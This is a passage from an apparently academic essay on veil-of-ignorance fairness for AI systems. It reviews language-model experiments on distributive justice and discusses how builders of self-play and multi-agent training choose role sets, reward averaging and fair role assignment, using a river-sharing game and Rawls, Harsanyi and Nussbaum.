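All four models avoided A. The model phi4 consistently chose D, which is perfectly equal, while gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C. Dong and colleagues describe gemma3's choices as utilitarian or risk-tolerant. But A has the highest average income, so B and C are utilitarian choices only if an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Moderate risk aversion would explain choosing B or C. Risk aversion would explain phi4's choice only if γ were about 4 or more, but a simple preference for equality would also explain it.

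A second survey gave each society low, moderate or high social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. Mobility makes no difference in D, where both groups earn the same. Yet of the 190 answers that chose D, none chose the low-mobility version, and phi4 chose the high-mobility version all 100 times. This could be a harmless way to break a tie, but it suggests that an attractive label can influence an answer even when it doesn't affect the outcome.

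In a third survey, the models knew their starting position and could stay or migrate. They chose C in 517 of 782 answers and D in only 43. Knowing their position may have influenced these choices, but C now also offered the highest mobility, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of lifting the veil.

### Dividing goods

Choosing a principle is easier than working out a fair division. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared the two tasks using problems from an earlier experiment with people. In one problem, three people value four goods differently. These are three of the possible divisions, with the value that each person places on what they receive:

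| Division | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| Highest minimum | 48 | 60 | 52 | 160 |
| Highest total | 48 | 20 | 97 | 165 |

The average rule selects the last division and the worst-off rule selects the second. Neither selects the equal division, which leaves everybody worse off than the second does. The equal division was still the most popular among people, at 33%. When Hosseini and Khanna asked four models to work out the fairest division, GPT-4o proposed the equal one once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. When given a list to pick from, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the equal division more than 80% of the time.

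A model can therefore show a concern for equality when it picks from a list of options but not when it has to construct an answer. Veil experiments usually offer such a list, so they may be a poor guide to how a model would divide goods on its own. Wording also affected the results, since all four models tended to maximize the total when the prompt asked for "an allocation" without mentioning fairness.

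Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients. As an outsider, GPT-4o most often proposed the division with the highest minimum, which gives the second person 60. When it took the second person's place, it most often proposed only 20 for itself. In another problem, it raised the third person's share from 43 to 52 when it took that person's place. The other models' shifts were also a mix of selfish and self-sacrificing, while people's answers didn't change significantly when they became recipients.

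*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found less self-sacrifice. Each participant was one of four pirates sharing ten items. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

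The question influenced which standard the models used in their answers. Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three models, which usually judged whether a share was acceptable by comparing it with an equal share or with what others had. If they were offered a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless nobody had anything to envy. A builder who asks "Is this split acceptable?" may therefore get an answer based on a different standard from the one the model would use to choose an option at an earlier stage.

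### Stated principles and later choices

Models that endorse a floor may not provide one when they control the resources. In Shi, Ma and colleagues' *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model assigns tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. The tasks represent job opportunities. Giving most of them to the most capable smaller models raises output but leaves the others with little. Most of the 20 models tested distributed the tasks very unequally, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a utilitarian preference for output over equality.

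The models weren't very good at maximizing output, though. A simple rule that favoured the workers with the best records achieved a return of 122 on the benchmark's scale, while the best model achieved 69. Grok 4 achieved 35, less than the 39 achieved by a rule that gave each task to the worker who had received the fewest, and its allocation was also less equal. Some of the inequality may therefore be due to poor allocation rather than a considered preference for total output.

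*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines the link between stated preferences and behaviour more directly. Models took 15 standard tests of preferences, such as concern for others' payoffs, and played three social dilemmas. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one dilemma helped somewhat to predict play in the others. A builder who wants to know what a model will do upstream would probably learn more from watching it play similar games than from asking about its principles.

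### Neuman's view from everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) gives a philosophical reason to take a model's answers seriously. Rawls's parties become impartial by losing information about who they are. People can't really do this, because a wealthy person who imagines the veil still has a lifetime of experience of being wealthy. A language model has no class, race or nationality of its own, but it has learned from the writing of people in many different positions. Neuman suggests it might therefore reach impartiality by combining standpoints instead of removing them, and calls the result a "view from everywhere".

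Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists four possible sources of impartial-sounding answers, all of which could produce much the same prose. A model might really reason without regard to identity and protect the worst-off. It might average the opinions in its training text, or it might repeat the norms of educated, English-speaking institutions. Finally, its developer might have rewarded it in later training for talking about fairness and inclusion.

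To distinguish them, Neuman proposes comparing a model's answers when the prompt gives it no identity, when the prompt assigns it one, and when the prompt doesn't reveal which position it will have. Some veiled prompts would specify equal chances of becoming each person, and others would weight the chances by population. Invented groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves would make it harder for the model to rely on familiar political opinions. Neuman would also compare models before and after their developers' later training. He promises data in the abstract, but the draft reports no results from these tests.

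In the river game, prompts like these could distinguish between three motives. The table shows which option a model with each motive would favour if its choice were binding.

| Prompt | Own expected payoff | Average rule | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| You farm upstream | Take | Split | Share |
| You farm downstream | Share | Split | Share |
| You have an even chance of either farm | Split | Split | Share |
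| There are three downstream farms, and you have an equal chance of each of the four | Share | Share | Share |

Concern for the average can be told apart from self-interest using the first two prompts, but not using a veiled prompt with even chances, where both favour split. If replacing "Orins" with the name of a real ethnic group also changed the answer, with the payoffs unchanged, the model would be responding to the name.

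Even if a model passed these tests, learning from many standpoints wouldn't settle how much each should count. Harsanyi's observer gives everyone the same weight, but people who write and publish more take up more of the training text, and Neuman acknowledges that they tend to be affluent and well connected. The amount of text by each group is thus a little like a role weight that nobody chose. Adding writing by neglected groups could help, but someone would have to decide how much to add, and so how much each group should count. Rawls's objection to Harsanyi's thin veil applies too, because a model that absorbs everyone's views also absorbs their prejudices.

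Neuman counts it as an advantage that a model has nothing to gain or lose, and warns that this may change as models become agents with lasting goals. But the choosers imagined by Harsanyi and Rawls will have to live in one of the positions, which gives them a reason to care how bad the worst one is. A model without a stake is more like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who judges other people's affairs from outside. A spectator can judge well, but its approval of split isn't evidence that anyone who might end up downstream would accept it.

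### Familiar questions and agreement among copies

Models have very probably read about Rawls, Harsanyi and the experiments their work inspired, so an answer from behind the veil may just repeat a well-known conclusion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives some idea of how much familiarity can matter. Shao used agents to recreate 100 human groups' discussions of a famous logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent was given the answer that one participant had held before the discussion.

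With the familiar puzzle, 84% of the groups in the model's reasoning mode agreed on the correct answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 25% did, and 74% agreed on a wrong answer. The new rule was also less natural, so memory may not explain the whole drop. A builder could describe the river game without mentioning a veil, justice or Rawls, and see whether the model still prefers the same option.

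The agents also reached full agreement far more often than people. In the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, 51% of the human groups did so, compared with 85% of the agent groups in the ordinary chat mode and 96% in the reasoning mode. Agreement among five people offers some evidence that different outlooks lead to the same conclusion, but agreement among five copies of one model offers much less, because the copies share the same training and probably the same mistakes.

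Other experiments have had similar results. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion made the estimates of mixed groups of models more accurate, but three copies of the same model did no better than that model's pooled independent answers. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that agents built on one model tend to choose the same policy whatever values the experimenters assign them, and that using a different model for each set of values reduces this tendency.

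Agents don't always converge, however. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines 1,980 discussions among five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views moved further apart during discussion, while human participants' views usually move closer together. The narrow starting point is the more basic problem, because objections that no agent holds are unlikely to come up.

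### Using models to explore consequences

Models may still be useful for choosing a principle. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argued early for using them as cheap experimental subjects. It accepts that every simulated person, like every economic model, is wrong in some respects, but argues that simulations may still be useful for exploring policies that would be too expensive to test on people. Deck and colleagues add that experimenters can vary an agent's language or memory in ways they can't with a human participant.

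A builder could, for instance, run a planned experiment on several models before recruiting people. If changing "worst-off" to "lowest-paid" reversed the models' answers, the builder would know to test both wordings on people. Models can also search for cases in which a principle has consequences that its supporters may not have expected. A model might find, for example, the earlier version of share that pays each farm only 3.01. Anyone can check such an example with simple arithmetic, so its value doesn't depend on whether the model is impartial or has a stake in the result.

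Flechtner recommends this sort of role, in which models support human reasoning and people keep the authority to decide. Neuman also wants models to advise, not decide, and uses the term "technocratic ventriloquism" for letting simulated people stand in for a community that a government ought to consult. A model can draft the objections that downstream farmers might raise against split. The farmers still need a chance to correct the list, because they may know that a farm fails below 4 units of water, which would change the choice from split to share.

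## Deciding who gets a role

A veil of ignorance makes a chooser impartial only between the positions they might end up in. So far the river game has had two, the upstream farm and the downstream farm. Suppose there is also a fishing village at the river mouth. It gets 9 if the upstream farmer shares and 0 if the farmer takes or splits, because then too little water reaches the fish.

| Option | Upstream | Downstream | Village | Average of the farms | Average of all three |
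|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 3.67 |
| Split | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Share | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.33 |

When the village is included, the average rule selects share instead of split, although the farmers' payoffs haven't changed. The worst-off rule selects share either way. A policy trained on the two farms alone learns to split, even though it is impartial between the farmers. More training wouldn't correct the policy, because the updates never include the village's payoff.

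In self-play, whoever writes the environment also writes the role set, the list of positions the agent might occupy. Programmers usually create a role when the game needs someone to make certain moves, so they can easily leave out the village by accident, because it makes no moves. Adding the village to the lottery isn't enough, because under the own-return update the upstream copy still takes as much as before. That copy's update also has to include the village's payoff.

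### People outside the contract

Rawls faced much the same problem. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that his theory fails people with disabilities, foreigners and animals. She notes in *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003) that Rawls saw the difficulty himself. He thought he could extend the theory to other nations and future generations, but described disability and the treatment of animals as "problems on which justice as fairness may fail".

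Rawls's parties don't know their talents, but they know their abilities fall within the normal range. They choose principles for "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". Rawls left the care of everyone else to a later stage, when legislators would know how common such needs were and what meeting them would cost. One of Nussbaum's examples is Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and other people have to wash, dress and feed her. By the time the legislators consider her, the parties have settled the basic principles and the list of primary goods, which includes income but not care.

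Nussbaum thinks Rawls couldn't have hidden disability behind the veil as well without changing much of his theory. He identified the worst-off by their income and wealth, but the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that two people with the same income may be able to do very different things with it, for instance if one of them uses a wheelchair in a city without ramps. Rawls also kept the traditional idea of a contract between rough equals who all expect to gain, which doesn't fit people whose support costs more than they produce. Finally, he based equal citizenship on the capacity to reason about one's own good and about justice, which Sesha lacks.

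Nussbaum traces part of the trouble to confusing who frames the principles with whom they are framed for. In a contract, people choose principles for themselves, so the two groups are the same. Training already separates them. The downstream farmer frames no principles and has no move, but the mean-return update still includes that farmer's payoff. It could include Sesha's in the same way.

Some of Rawls's defenders think the veil can include her too. In *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (2007), Stark keeps the assumption of full cooperation when the parties choose basic principles but drops it when they set a social minimum. Since they might turn out to be unable to cooperate, they would choose a high and comprehensive minimum. Stark's theory is meant both to meet the needs of people who can't contribute and to compensate those who do. Wong, in *Cognitive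 Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, argues that it would be irrational for the parties to exclude people with severe cognitive disabilities. Richardson, in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled* (2006), argues that reciprocity, the apparent obstacle, was central to Rawls's thought in the 1950s but isn't an independent commitment of his mature theory.

Nussbaum would replace the contract with her capabilities approach, which guarantees everyone a threshold level of ten capabilities, including bodily health, emotional attachment and play. Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, objects to giving up the contract because a state that coerces people who can understand reasons owes them a justification, and the contract identifies principles that they have reason to accept. This is a good argument for keeping a contract to justify rules to people who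 can understand the justification. It doesn't determine whose interests the rules must serve, and Stark agrees that defenders of the contract need some other way to include people who can't reason.

Having a role doesn't guarantee much protection under the average rule. Suppose the payoffs measure water, and the downstream farmer has a disability and must spend half the value of every harvest on help with the work. In terms of well-being, take is worth 10 to the upstream farmer and 0.5 to the downstream farmer, split is worth 9 and 1.5, and share is worth 5 and 2.5. Take and split tie at an average of 5.25, and if the help cost any more, the average rule would select take. The average rule gives the downstream farmer less because each unit of water does that farmer less good. The worst-off rule still selects share.

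That calculation also treats the cost of help as fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, theorists have only recently begun to take disabled scholars' arguments seriously, including the view that disability is a human variation that existing norms and infrastructure accommodate poorly. Nussbaum similarly argues that nobody expects ordinary workers to climb stairs built for giants, yet employers expect wheelchair users to manage without ramps. A builder of a self-play environment who gives a disabled role a permanently low payoff may have left out the option of changing the surroundings.

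### Foreigners and a second veil

Rawls dealt with foreigners by adding a second veil. The parties in each society first choose its principles as though it had no contact with any other. Representatives of the nations then choose rules for how nations treat one another, without knowing how powerful their own nation is. They mostly choose the rules of existing international law, such as keeping treaties and going to war only in self-defence.

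Nussbaum objects that a state's representative might not speak for the people the state excludes from power, and that real nations are neither self-sufficient nor roughly equal. She gives figures for life expectancy at birth in 2000 of 79.7 years in Sweden and 38.9 in Sierra Leone. The second veil can do little about such a gap, because the first stage has already fixed each country's economic arrangements.

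The order of the stages can decide the result. Suppose the two farms are in one country and the village is in another. If the farmers choose first under the average rule, they adopt split. If the two countries then agree not to interfere with each other, the village gets 0. A single draw over all three positions would have selected share.

Some of Rawls's followers favour a single global bargain of this kind. Nussbaum finds it more promising than a two-stage bargain, but thinks it can't support redistribution to poor countries without giving up much of the contract approach. Bargaining in two stages carries the same danger when several companies each train an agent for their own customers and only afterwards agree on how the agents should treat each other. Each agent could be impartial among its own company's customers and still harm the other companies' customers.

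### Future generations

Rawls's parties all belong to the same generation, though they don't know which one. This creates a problem because they can't change whether earlier generations saved. If they care only about themselves, they will save nothing.

Rawls first solved this by treating the parties as heads of families who care about their nearest descendants. The philosopher Jane English and others criticized this assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested that the parties could instead assume that all earlier generations had followed the same principle the parties were choosing for later ones.

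This revision does for generations what the mean-return update does for copies. Suppose there are ten generations, and each can give up 1 unit so that the next one gains 3. A generation that takes its inheritance as fixed is better off by 1 if it doesn't save. But if it chooses a rule that also binds its predecessors, it can choose one that requires everyone to save. The first generation then loses 1, and the other nine each give up 1 and receive 3, so the average gain is 1.7. Saving would still fail the worst-off rule because the first generation loses, so Rawls still needs his separate principle for savings.

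Including future people in the role set doesn't settle how much they count. Solferino and Solferino (2026), in *The Entangled Veil*, assume as an axiom that the veil gives every generation equal weight. But reinforcement learning programs commonly discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for every step of delay. In a simulation that runs long enough to affect later generations, this factor becomes a role weight, even if the builder chose it only to make learning steadier. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%.

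### Hiding species behind the veil

Rawls wrote that we owe animals compassion, but that they fall outside the theory of justice. In *Animal Rights*, Rowlands (2009) tries to show that Rawls's own reasoning brings them in.

The argument is that the veil hides class and talent because nobody earns them, so nobody is morally entitled to the advantages they bring. Nobody earns being rational or human either, so the veil should hide those properties too. The chooser must be rational to choose, but needn't stay rational once the veil lifts. Even a human chooser would be foolish to rely on staying rational, since an accident or old age could prevent it.

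Rowlands also finds Rawls less definite about animals than his reputation suggests. Rawls said that anyone with a conception of their own good and a capacity for a sense of justice is owed justice, but he left open whether having these is necessary. He qualified his remarks about excluding animals with phrases such as "presumably" and "or so it is generally believed". Rowlands attributes the exclusion to a remnant of Thomas Hobbes's view that people have reason to make contracts only with those who can help or harm them. If a single chooser can occupy the original position, as Rawls allowed, requiring the parties to have roughly equal power makes no sense.

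In Rowlands's view, morality covers whatever the chooser "could rationally worry about being". Rocks therefore don't get a role, even though a veil that hides every unearned property must also hide whether one can feel anything. Rowlands imagines God warning him that he may come back as a rock. He asks whether he would feel anything, learns that he wouldn't, and decides that he needn't plan for it.

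Another objection is that no human being could have been a dog. Rowlands agrees, but points out that you couldn't have been a person with different parents either. He treats the veil as a restriction on reasoning, so it doesn't have to describe anything that could happen. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that human beings constructed morality to make life together possible. Rowlands replies that even if morality began this way, it doesn't follow that it covers only human beings today.

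Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, observes that Rowlands relies on a non-standard interpretation of the veil. That seems right, because Rawls designed his parties to represent citizens who can reason about justice. But this is a serious objection only if the aim is to interpret Rawls. A builder who can design the veil freely can still ask whether there is a good reason to let the chooser know its species.

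Rowlands applies his version to eating meat. Someone who might turn out to be a human or a farm animal has to compare the loss of some enjoyable meals with the loss of a life. He concludes that people who can live healthily without meat ought to do so, even if farmers treat their animals well. He doesn't think people have to protect gazelles from lions, because the person choosing might turn out to be a lion and starve.

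The argument about lions shows why the odds matter. Prey animals greatly outnumber predators, so a chooser with an equal chance of being any individual animal would have little reason to worry about being a lion. Rowlands's other argument is better. Without predators, prey animals multiply until many die of disease or hunger, so even a gazelle might not want protection from predators.

The argument about meat has a more basic problem. As Nussbaum remarks, the meat industry brings countless animals into the world that would otherwise never have existed. If everybody stopped eating meat, most of the cows that the chooser imagines becoming would never be born, so the change would not give them longer lives.

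### Choices that change who exists

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being each person. This works well if the same people exist whatever the observer chooses. Suppose instead that one policy leads to two people with a utility of 6 each, and another leads to four people with 5 each.

| Measure | Two people at 6 | Four people at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of those who exist | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 20 |
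| Average over four possible people, counting 0 for anyone who never exists | 3 | 5 |

An observer who is certain to exist prefers the first policy, but an observer who might be any of four possible people, two of whom never exist under the first policy, prefers the second. If there are N possible people and those who never exist count as having zero utility, the second observer's expected utility is the total utility divided by N. N is the same for every policy, so this observer ranks policies by total utility.

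So the choice between the average and the total depends on whether the observer might never exist, and equal chances alone can't settle that. Harsanyi thought the average gave much better results than the total when population size varies. Rawls rejected both as principles of justice, but agreed that his parties would prefer the average to the total, because they care how well their own lives go, not how many other lives there are.

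The philosopher Derek Parfit objected in 1984 to the assumption that the chooser will certainly exist. He compared it to choosing a principle that would disadvantage women while assuming one will certainly be a man. But he didn't think dropping the assumption would repair the veil, because we can imagine a history in which we never existed, but we can't suppose that in the actual world we might turn out never to exist.

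The average also has strange implications. If two people have terrible lives at −10, adding a third person at −9 raises the average to about −9.67, so creating another terrible life counts as an improvement. Adding someone with an excellent life can count as making things worse, if everybody else's life is even better. The total avoids both results but leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Thirteen people at 1 count as better than two people at 6 because their total is higher, even if a life at 1 is barely worth living.

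The total also depends on where zero is. Subtracting the same number from everyone's utility can reverse the ranking when the population varies, though not when it is fixed. If a life is worth living only above a utility of c, the totals become 12 − 2c for the two people and 20 − 4c for the four, so the larger population is better only if c is below 4. Harsanyi measured utility by preferences between gambles over lives, but those preferences don't determine the zero, because none of the gambles includes a chance of never having lived.

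Nussbaum notes that the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer can count the births of farm animals as a gain but must then subtract their suffering. She thinks it is unclear what the total would be, and she doubts that these births are good at all if people breed the animals only as tools. In her own approach, she attaches no importance to larger numbers as such and considers only how existing creatures fare.

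A programmer can choose between maximizing total and average reward without realizing it. Programs with a varying number of agents often store rewards in a list of fixed length, with zeros in the unused places. Dividing the sum of the rewards by the length of the list trains the policy to maximize the total, while dividing by the number of agents present trains it to maximize the average.

The second method is dangerous if the policy can affect who stays in the game. Suppose the upstream farmer in the two-farm game could dam the river, get 10 and drive the downstream farmer off the land. If the program stops counting the farmer who has left, damming averages 10, more than the 6 from split. If it keeps counting that farmer at 0, damming averages only 5. Removing someone who is already there is also morally different from never creating them, so a builder shouldn't treat both as an empty place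 in the list.

### Writing the role set

A builder can start looking for the missing roles by asking who is better or worse off under each option. In the river game, that means considering everyone the water affects all the way to the sea, including those downstream of the last player who can make a move.

A role that can't act or report still needs a payoff. Villagers can say how they are doing, but a builder would have to judge how the fish are doing from signs such as survival, growth or behaviour. Nussbaum warns that satisfaction can be misleading, because people and animals adapt to bad conditions. Dogs that experimenters had trained into helplessness found it very hard to start moving about of their own accord. An animal that has never known a better life may show no sign of missing one. She proposes comparing what a creature can do with what a flourishing member of its species can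 do. This requires a judgement about what flourishing involves, which the animal can't correct.

Whoever writes such a payoff has much the same power as a trustee. Thomas Scanlon suggested trustees as one way for a contract theory to include those who can't take part. Nussbaum rejects the idea for Rawls's theory because dependants would then count only if one of the contracting parties cared about them. Giving each dependant a separate payoff avoids that objection, since the payoff can count directly in the average. But the person who writes it could still get it wrong, or choose numbers that suit the farmers.

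The builder also has to decide whether to give a group one role or several. The village's 9 under share might be an average over ten families, of which nine get 10 and one gets 0. Treating the village as one role hides the family with nothing. If each family has its own role, the lowest payoff under share is 0, the same as under take and split, so the worst-off rule no longer ranks share above them. Leximin would still select share, because it leaves one family with nothing while the other two options leave all ten with nothing. Separate roles also raise the village's combined weight from 1/3 (one role of three) to 5/6 (ten roles of twelve). A builder who gives each family in the village a role should do the same for any families that share a farm.

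A builder can also neglect the village by including it but drawing it rarely. If the village's payoff has weight v and the two farms divide the rest equally, split is worth 6(1 − v) and share is worth 5(1 − v) + 9v, so share is better only if v is above 1/10. If the program learns from one randomly drawn payoff each episode and draws the village's once in twenty episodes, split is worth 5.7 and share 5.2, so the policy learns to split.

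The same arithmetic can help when we don't know whether a being has any interests. Suppose the third role belongs to the fish instead of the villagers, with the same payoffs of 0, 0 and 9, and the builder thinks there is a probability p that fish can feel anything. If each farm counts fully and the fish count in proportion to p, the expected totals are 12 for split and 10 + 9p for share, so share is better if p is above 2/9, or about 22%. Weighting the fish this way seems better than leaving them out until someone proves that they can suffer, though the builder still has to judge how large their payoffs would be.

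Playing a position in self-play doesn't by itself give an AI system a role of its own. Copies of a program fill every position in the river game, but the payoffs represent how well farmers do. Giving a reward of 3 to the copy that plays the downstream farmer doesn't show that anything has gone well or badly for the copy itself. Neuman considers language models as possible choosers behind a veil, not as holders of a role. By Rowlands's test, an AI system would need a role of its own only if there were something it was like to be that system. Neither Neuman nor Rowlands argues that any current system meets that condition.

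### Whether a veil can settle its own membership

One way to avoid choosing members would be to give everything a role and let its payoffs determine whether it affects the result. Under the average rule, adding a rock that gets 0 whatever happens doesn't change which option wins. In the two-farm game, it lowers the averages to 3.67 for take, 4 for split and 3.33 for share, so split still wins. This approach doesn't work under the worst-off rule, because the rock makes all three options tie at 0.

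It also doesn't settle who gets a role, because giving the rock 0 under every option already assumes that nothing can be good or bad for it. A tree is a harder case, because it grows better with more water but presumably feels nothing. The tree affects the choice if the builder measures its payoff by growth, but not if the builder measures it by experience. Rowlands's test has the same limitation, because it excludes rocks and trees on the basis of his existing view that only beings with experiences have anything to worry about.

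Another way would be to let people behind a veil vote on who gets a role, knowing that the average rule will then select the option. If the voters have an equal chance of being either farmer, they expect 6 from leaving the village out, which leads to split, and 5 from including it, which leads to share, so they vote to leave it out. If they might also be the village, they expect 4 from leaving it out and 6.33 from including it, so they vote to include it. Both groups are impartial among the positions they might hold, but each votes for the set of roles it started with.

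Somebody has to decide who may vote before the veil can be applied, and the reasons for that decision must come from outside the veil. Nussbaum appeals to the dignity of living creatures, Rowlands to the capacity for experience, and Rawls to the capacity to cooperate on fair terms. The village has a claim on any of these grounds, since its people can suffer, reason and cooperate as well as the farmers can. The fish have a claim on only some of them. A builder who leaves the fish out has to defend that choice directly, because the farmers' agreement behind a veil can't justify it to anyone who was left out of the agreement.

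## Checking the trained policy role by role

After choosing the role set and training a policy, a builder still has to check whether the policy is impartial. The result can depend on whether they check before or after the program assigns the roles. Suppose the policy in the two-farm river game has learned to take. The table compares three ways of placing copies A and B over many seasons.

| How the copies get their farms | Expected payoffs before any draw | Average over many seasons | Payoffs in each season |
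|---|---|---|---|
| A new fair lot every season | 5.5 for each | About 5.5 for each | 10 and 1 |
| One fair lot for life | 5.5 for each | 10 for one, 1 for the other | 10 and 1 |
| A always upstream | 10 for A, 1 for B | 10 for A, 1 for B | 10 and 1 |

Both lotteries give the copies equal prospects before the draw, but their payoffs even out over time only if lots are drawn again every season. None of the three arrangements changes what happens within a season, because that depends on the policy. If farmers can store their harvest, they may care mainly about the long-run average. But if a farm fails whenever it gets less than 2, the "take" policy ruins somebody in the first season under all three arrangements.

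### Whether equal chances matter in themselves

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that Harsanyi's theory overlooks the value of a fair chance. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) presents his example. A government must give an indivisible good to one of two identical people, and can either choose the first person outright or toss a coin. Average utility is the same either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Likewise, in the river game, split averages 6 whether the copies draw lots or A always farms upstream.

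Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make anything fairer. Even if they did, he added, an official lottery would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and life history have already distributed people's chances. He asked why an official draw should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

Grant and colleagues, whose version of the impartial observer distinguishes two kinds of lottery, trace the dispute to this reply. If A always gets the good, an observer who might be either person still has an even chance of getting it. But that chance is only imagined, and B has no real chance. They prove that their observer prefers real chances exactly when the observer's formula gives diminishing weight to each person's expected utility as it rises. With square roots, for example, split scores 2.37 if A always farms upstream (the average of √9 and √3) and 2.45 if a lot decides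 who does (√6).

Harsanyi's reply seems weak when the copies act for two real farmers, since a programmer rather than nature put A upstream, perhaps only because A came first in a list. Drawing lots also protects against favouritism. A judge made this point after sailors in 1841 put passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots.

A further objection is that if one coin toss is good, the government should ignore the result and toss again, and so never decide. Epstein and Segal answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, so the two people no longer have equal claims. They propose a family of formulas that value equal chances. One of these multiplies the two people's expected utilities, which gives the following scores in the river game:

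| Option | A always upstream | Fair lot |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 10 | 30.25 |
| Split | 27 | 36 |
| Share | 25 | 25 |

Split with a fair lot scores highest. Take with a fair lot also scores higher than share, although it leaves somebody with 1 every season. A policy can therefore score well by giving everyone an equal chance, even if its results are very unequal.

The Big Questions' blog post *What's Fair is Fair* (2015) illustrates this worry with 500 children who end up in bad schools through no fault of their own, however officials assign the places. The post's question is how a coin toss can then be fairer than assigning places by skin colour. One answer is that skin colour may also count against the same children when they look for homes and jobs, while separate coin tosses spread the bad luck around. Still, a coin toss doesn't make any school better. Another example in the post is a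 coin that each child's ancestors tossed generations ago. Drawing lots once for lifetime places on the river is similar, because the draw is fair but one farmer has to live with the result every season.

A builder who uses the average rule doesn't have to choose between the two viewpoints. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible when the probabilities are known, but not when they are uncertain. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, only utilitarian formulas belong to both their ex ante and their ex post families. The worst-off rule requires a choice because it selects "split" when applied before a fair draw and "share" when applied afterwards.

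A builder who looks only at payoffs after the draw can't use either rule to detect that A is always upstream. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, make the general point that a theory can't favour the coin toss if it values each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines those values. The philosopher John Broome's remedy is to include the procedure in the description of the outcome, so that getting 3 after a fair draw differs from getting 3 without having had a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this leaves open exactly how to describe the outcomes. Still, the remedy suggests that a builder should record how each copy got its role, along with its payoff.

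### What a symmetric policy guarantees

Rewarding a team for its joint success can produce a very uneven division of labour. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. When each pursuer was rewarded only for its own captures, the team did badly unless the pursuers were faster than the evader. When all three shared the reward, they kept catching the evader even when they moved at about half its speed, but two of them learned to herd it towards the third, which made most of the captures.

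The pursuers all received the same reward in training, so the arrangement is unfair only if a capture is worth something extra to whoever makes it. That would be true if the pursuers had different owners who earned money for each capture.

To fix this, Grupen and colleagues gave all three pursuers identical policies, so that if two of them swapped positions, they would also swap actions. They prove that each pursuer then has the same distribution of rewards if the pursuers are equally capable and no pursuer is more likely than another to start in a given position. In the experiments, captures were spread much more evenly among the pursuers. However, the team's success rate fell steeply once the pursuers were slower than 0.9 times the evader's speed, because slow pursuers need to divide the work and identical policies prevented this.

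A softer version let the policies differ but penalized pursuers for acting differently from their teammates. This barely reduced success, if at all, at speeds down to 0.8, although too high a penalty made the team do worse than with identical policies. Another possible remedy is to pick one pursuer at random as the catcher before each chase. The catcher and the helpers could then act differently under a shared policy, and captures would even out among the pursuers over many chases.

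Their measure of fairness is how much one learns about the rewards from knowing which pursuer is which. Zero means that identity reveals nothing. The pursuers also score close to zero when they are too slow to catch anything, because they all fail equally. In the river game, the policy "take" scores zero if a fair lot assigns the roles every season, because each copy is equally likely to get 10 or 1. If A is always upstream, "take" scores one bit, the highest possible score for two copies. So the measure can detect favouritism between copies, but not a policy that treats one role badly.

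### Choosing who leads

A builder can also change who gets the better role. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which a leader moves first and the others respond. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower copies the leader. If the leader cooperates, the leader gets 2 and the follower 1. If the leader defects, they get 3 and −2. An episode has four steps, so two players could end up with these totals:

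| Leadership | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player always leads and defects | 12 | −8 |
| Players alternate and defect when leading | 2 | 2 |
| Players alternate and cooperate when leading | 6 | 6 |

Alternating makes the totals equal, but the players still do much worse than if both cooperated when leading. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore add a mediator, a separate learner that picks the leader at each step to raise the lowest total. It records past rewards, so it can favour agents that have led fairly. At the last step, agents have no future leadership to lose, so the mediator can instead threaten to transfer rewards between them.

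The experiments compared the mediator with a fixed leader, alternating leaders and leaders chosen by vote in two- and four-player games. The mediator achieved the highest minimum return overall and came close to the best possible result in the prisoner's dilemma. Alternating leaders helped only partly. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree.

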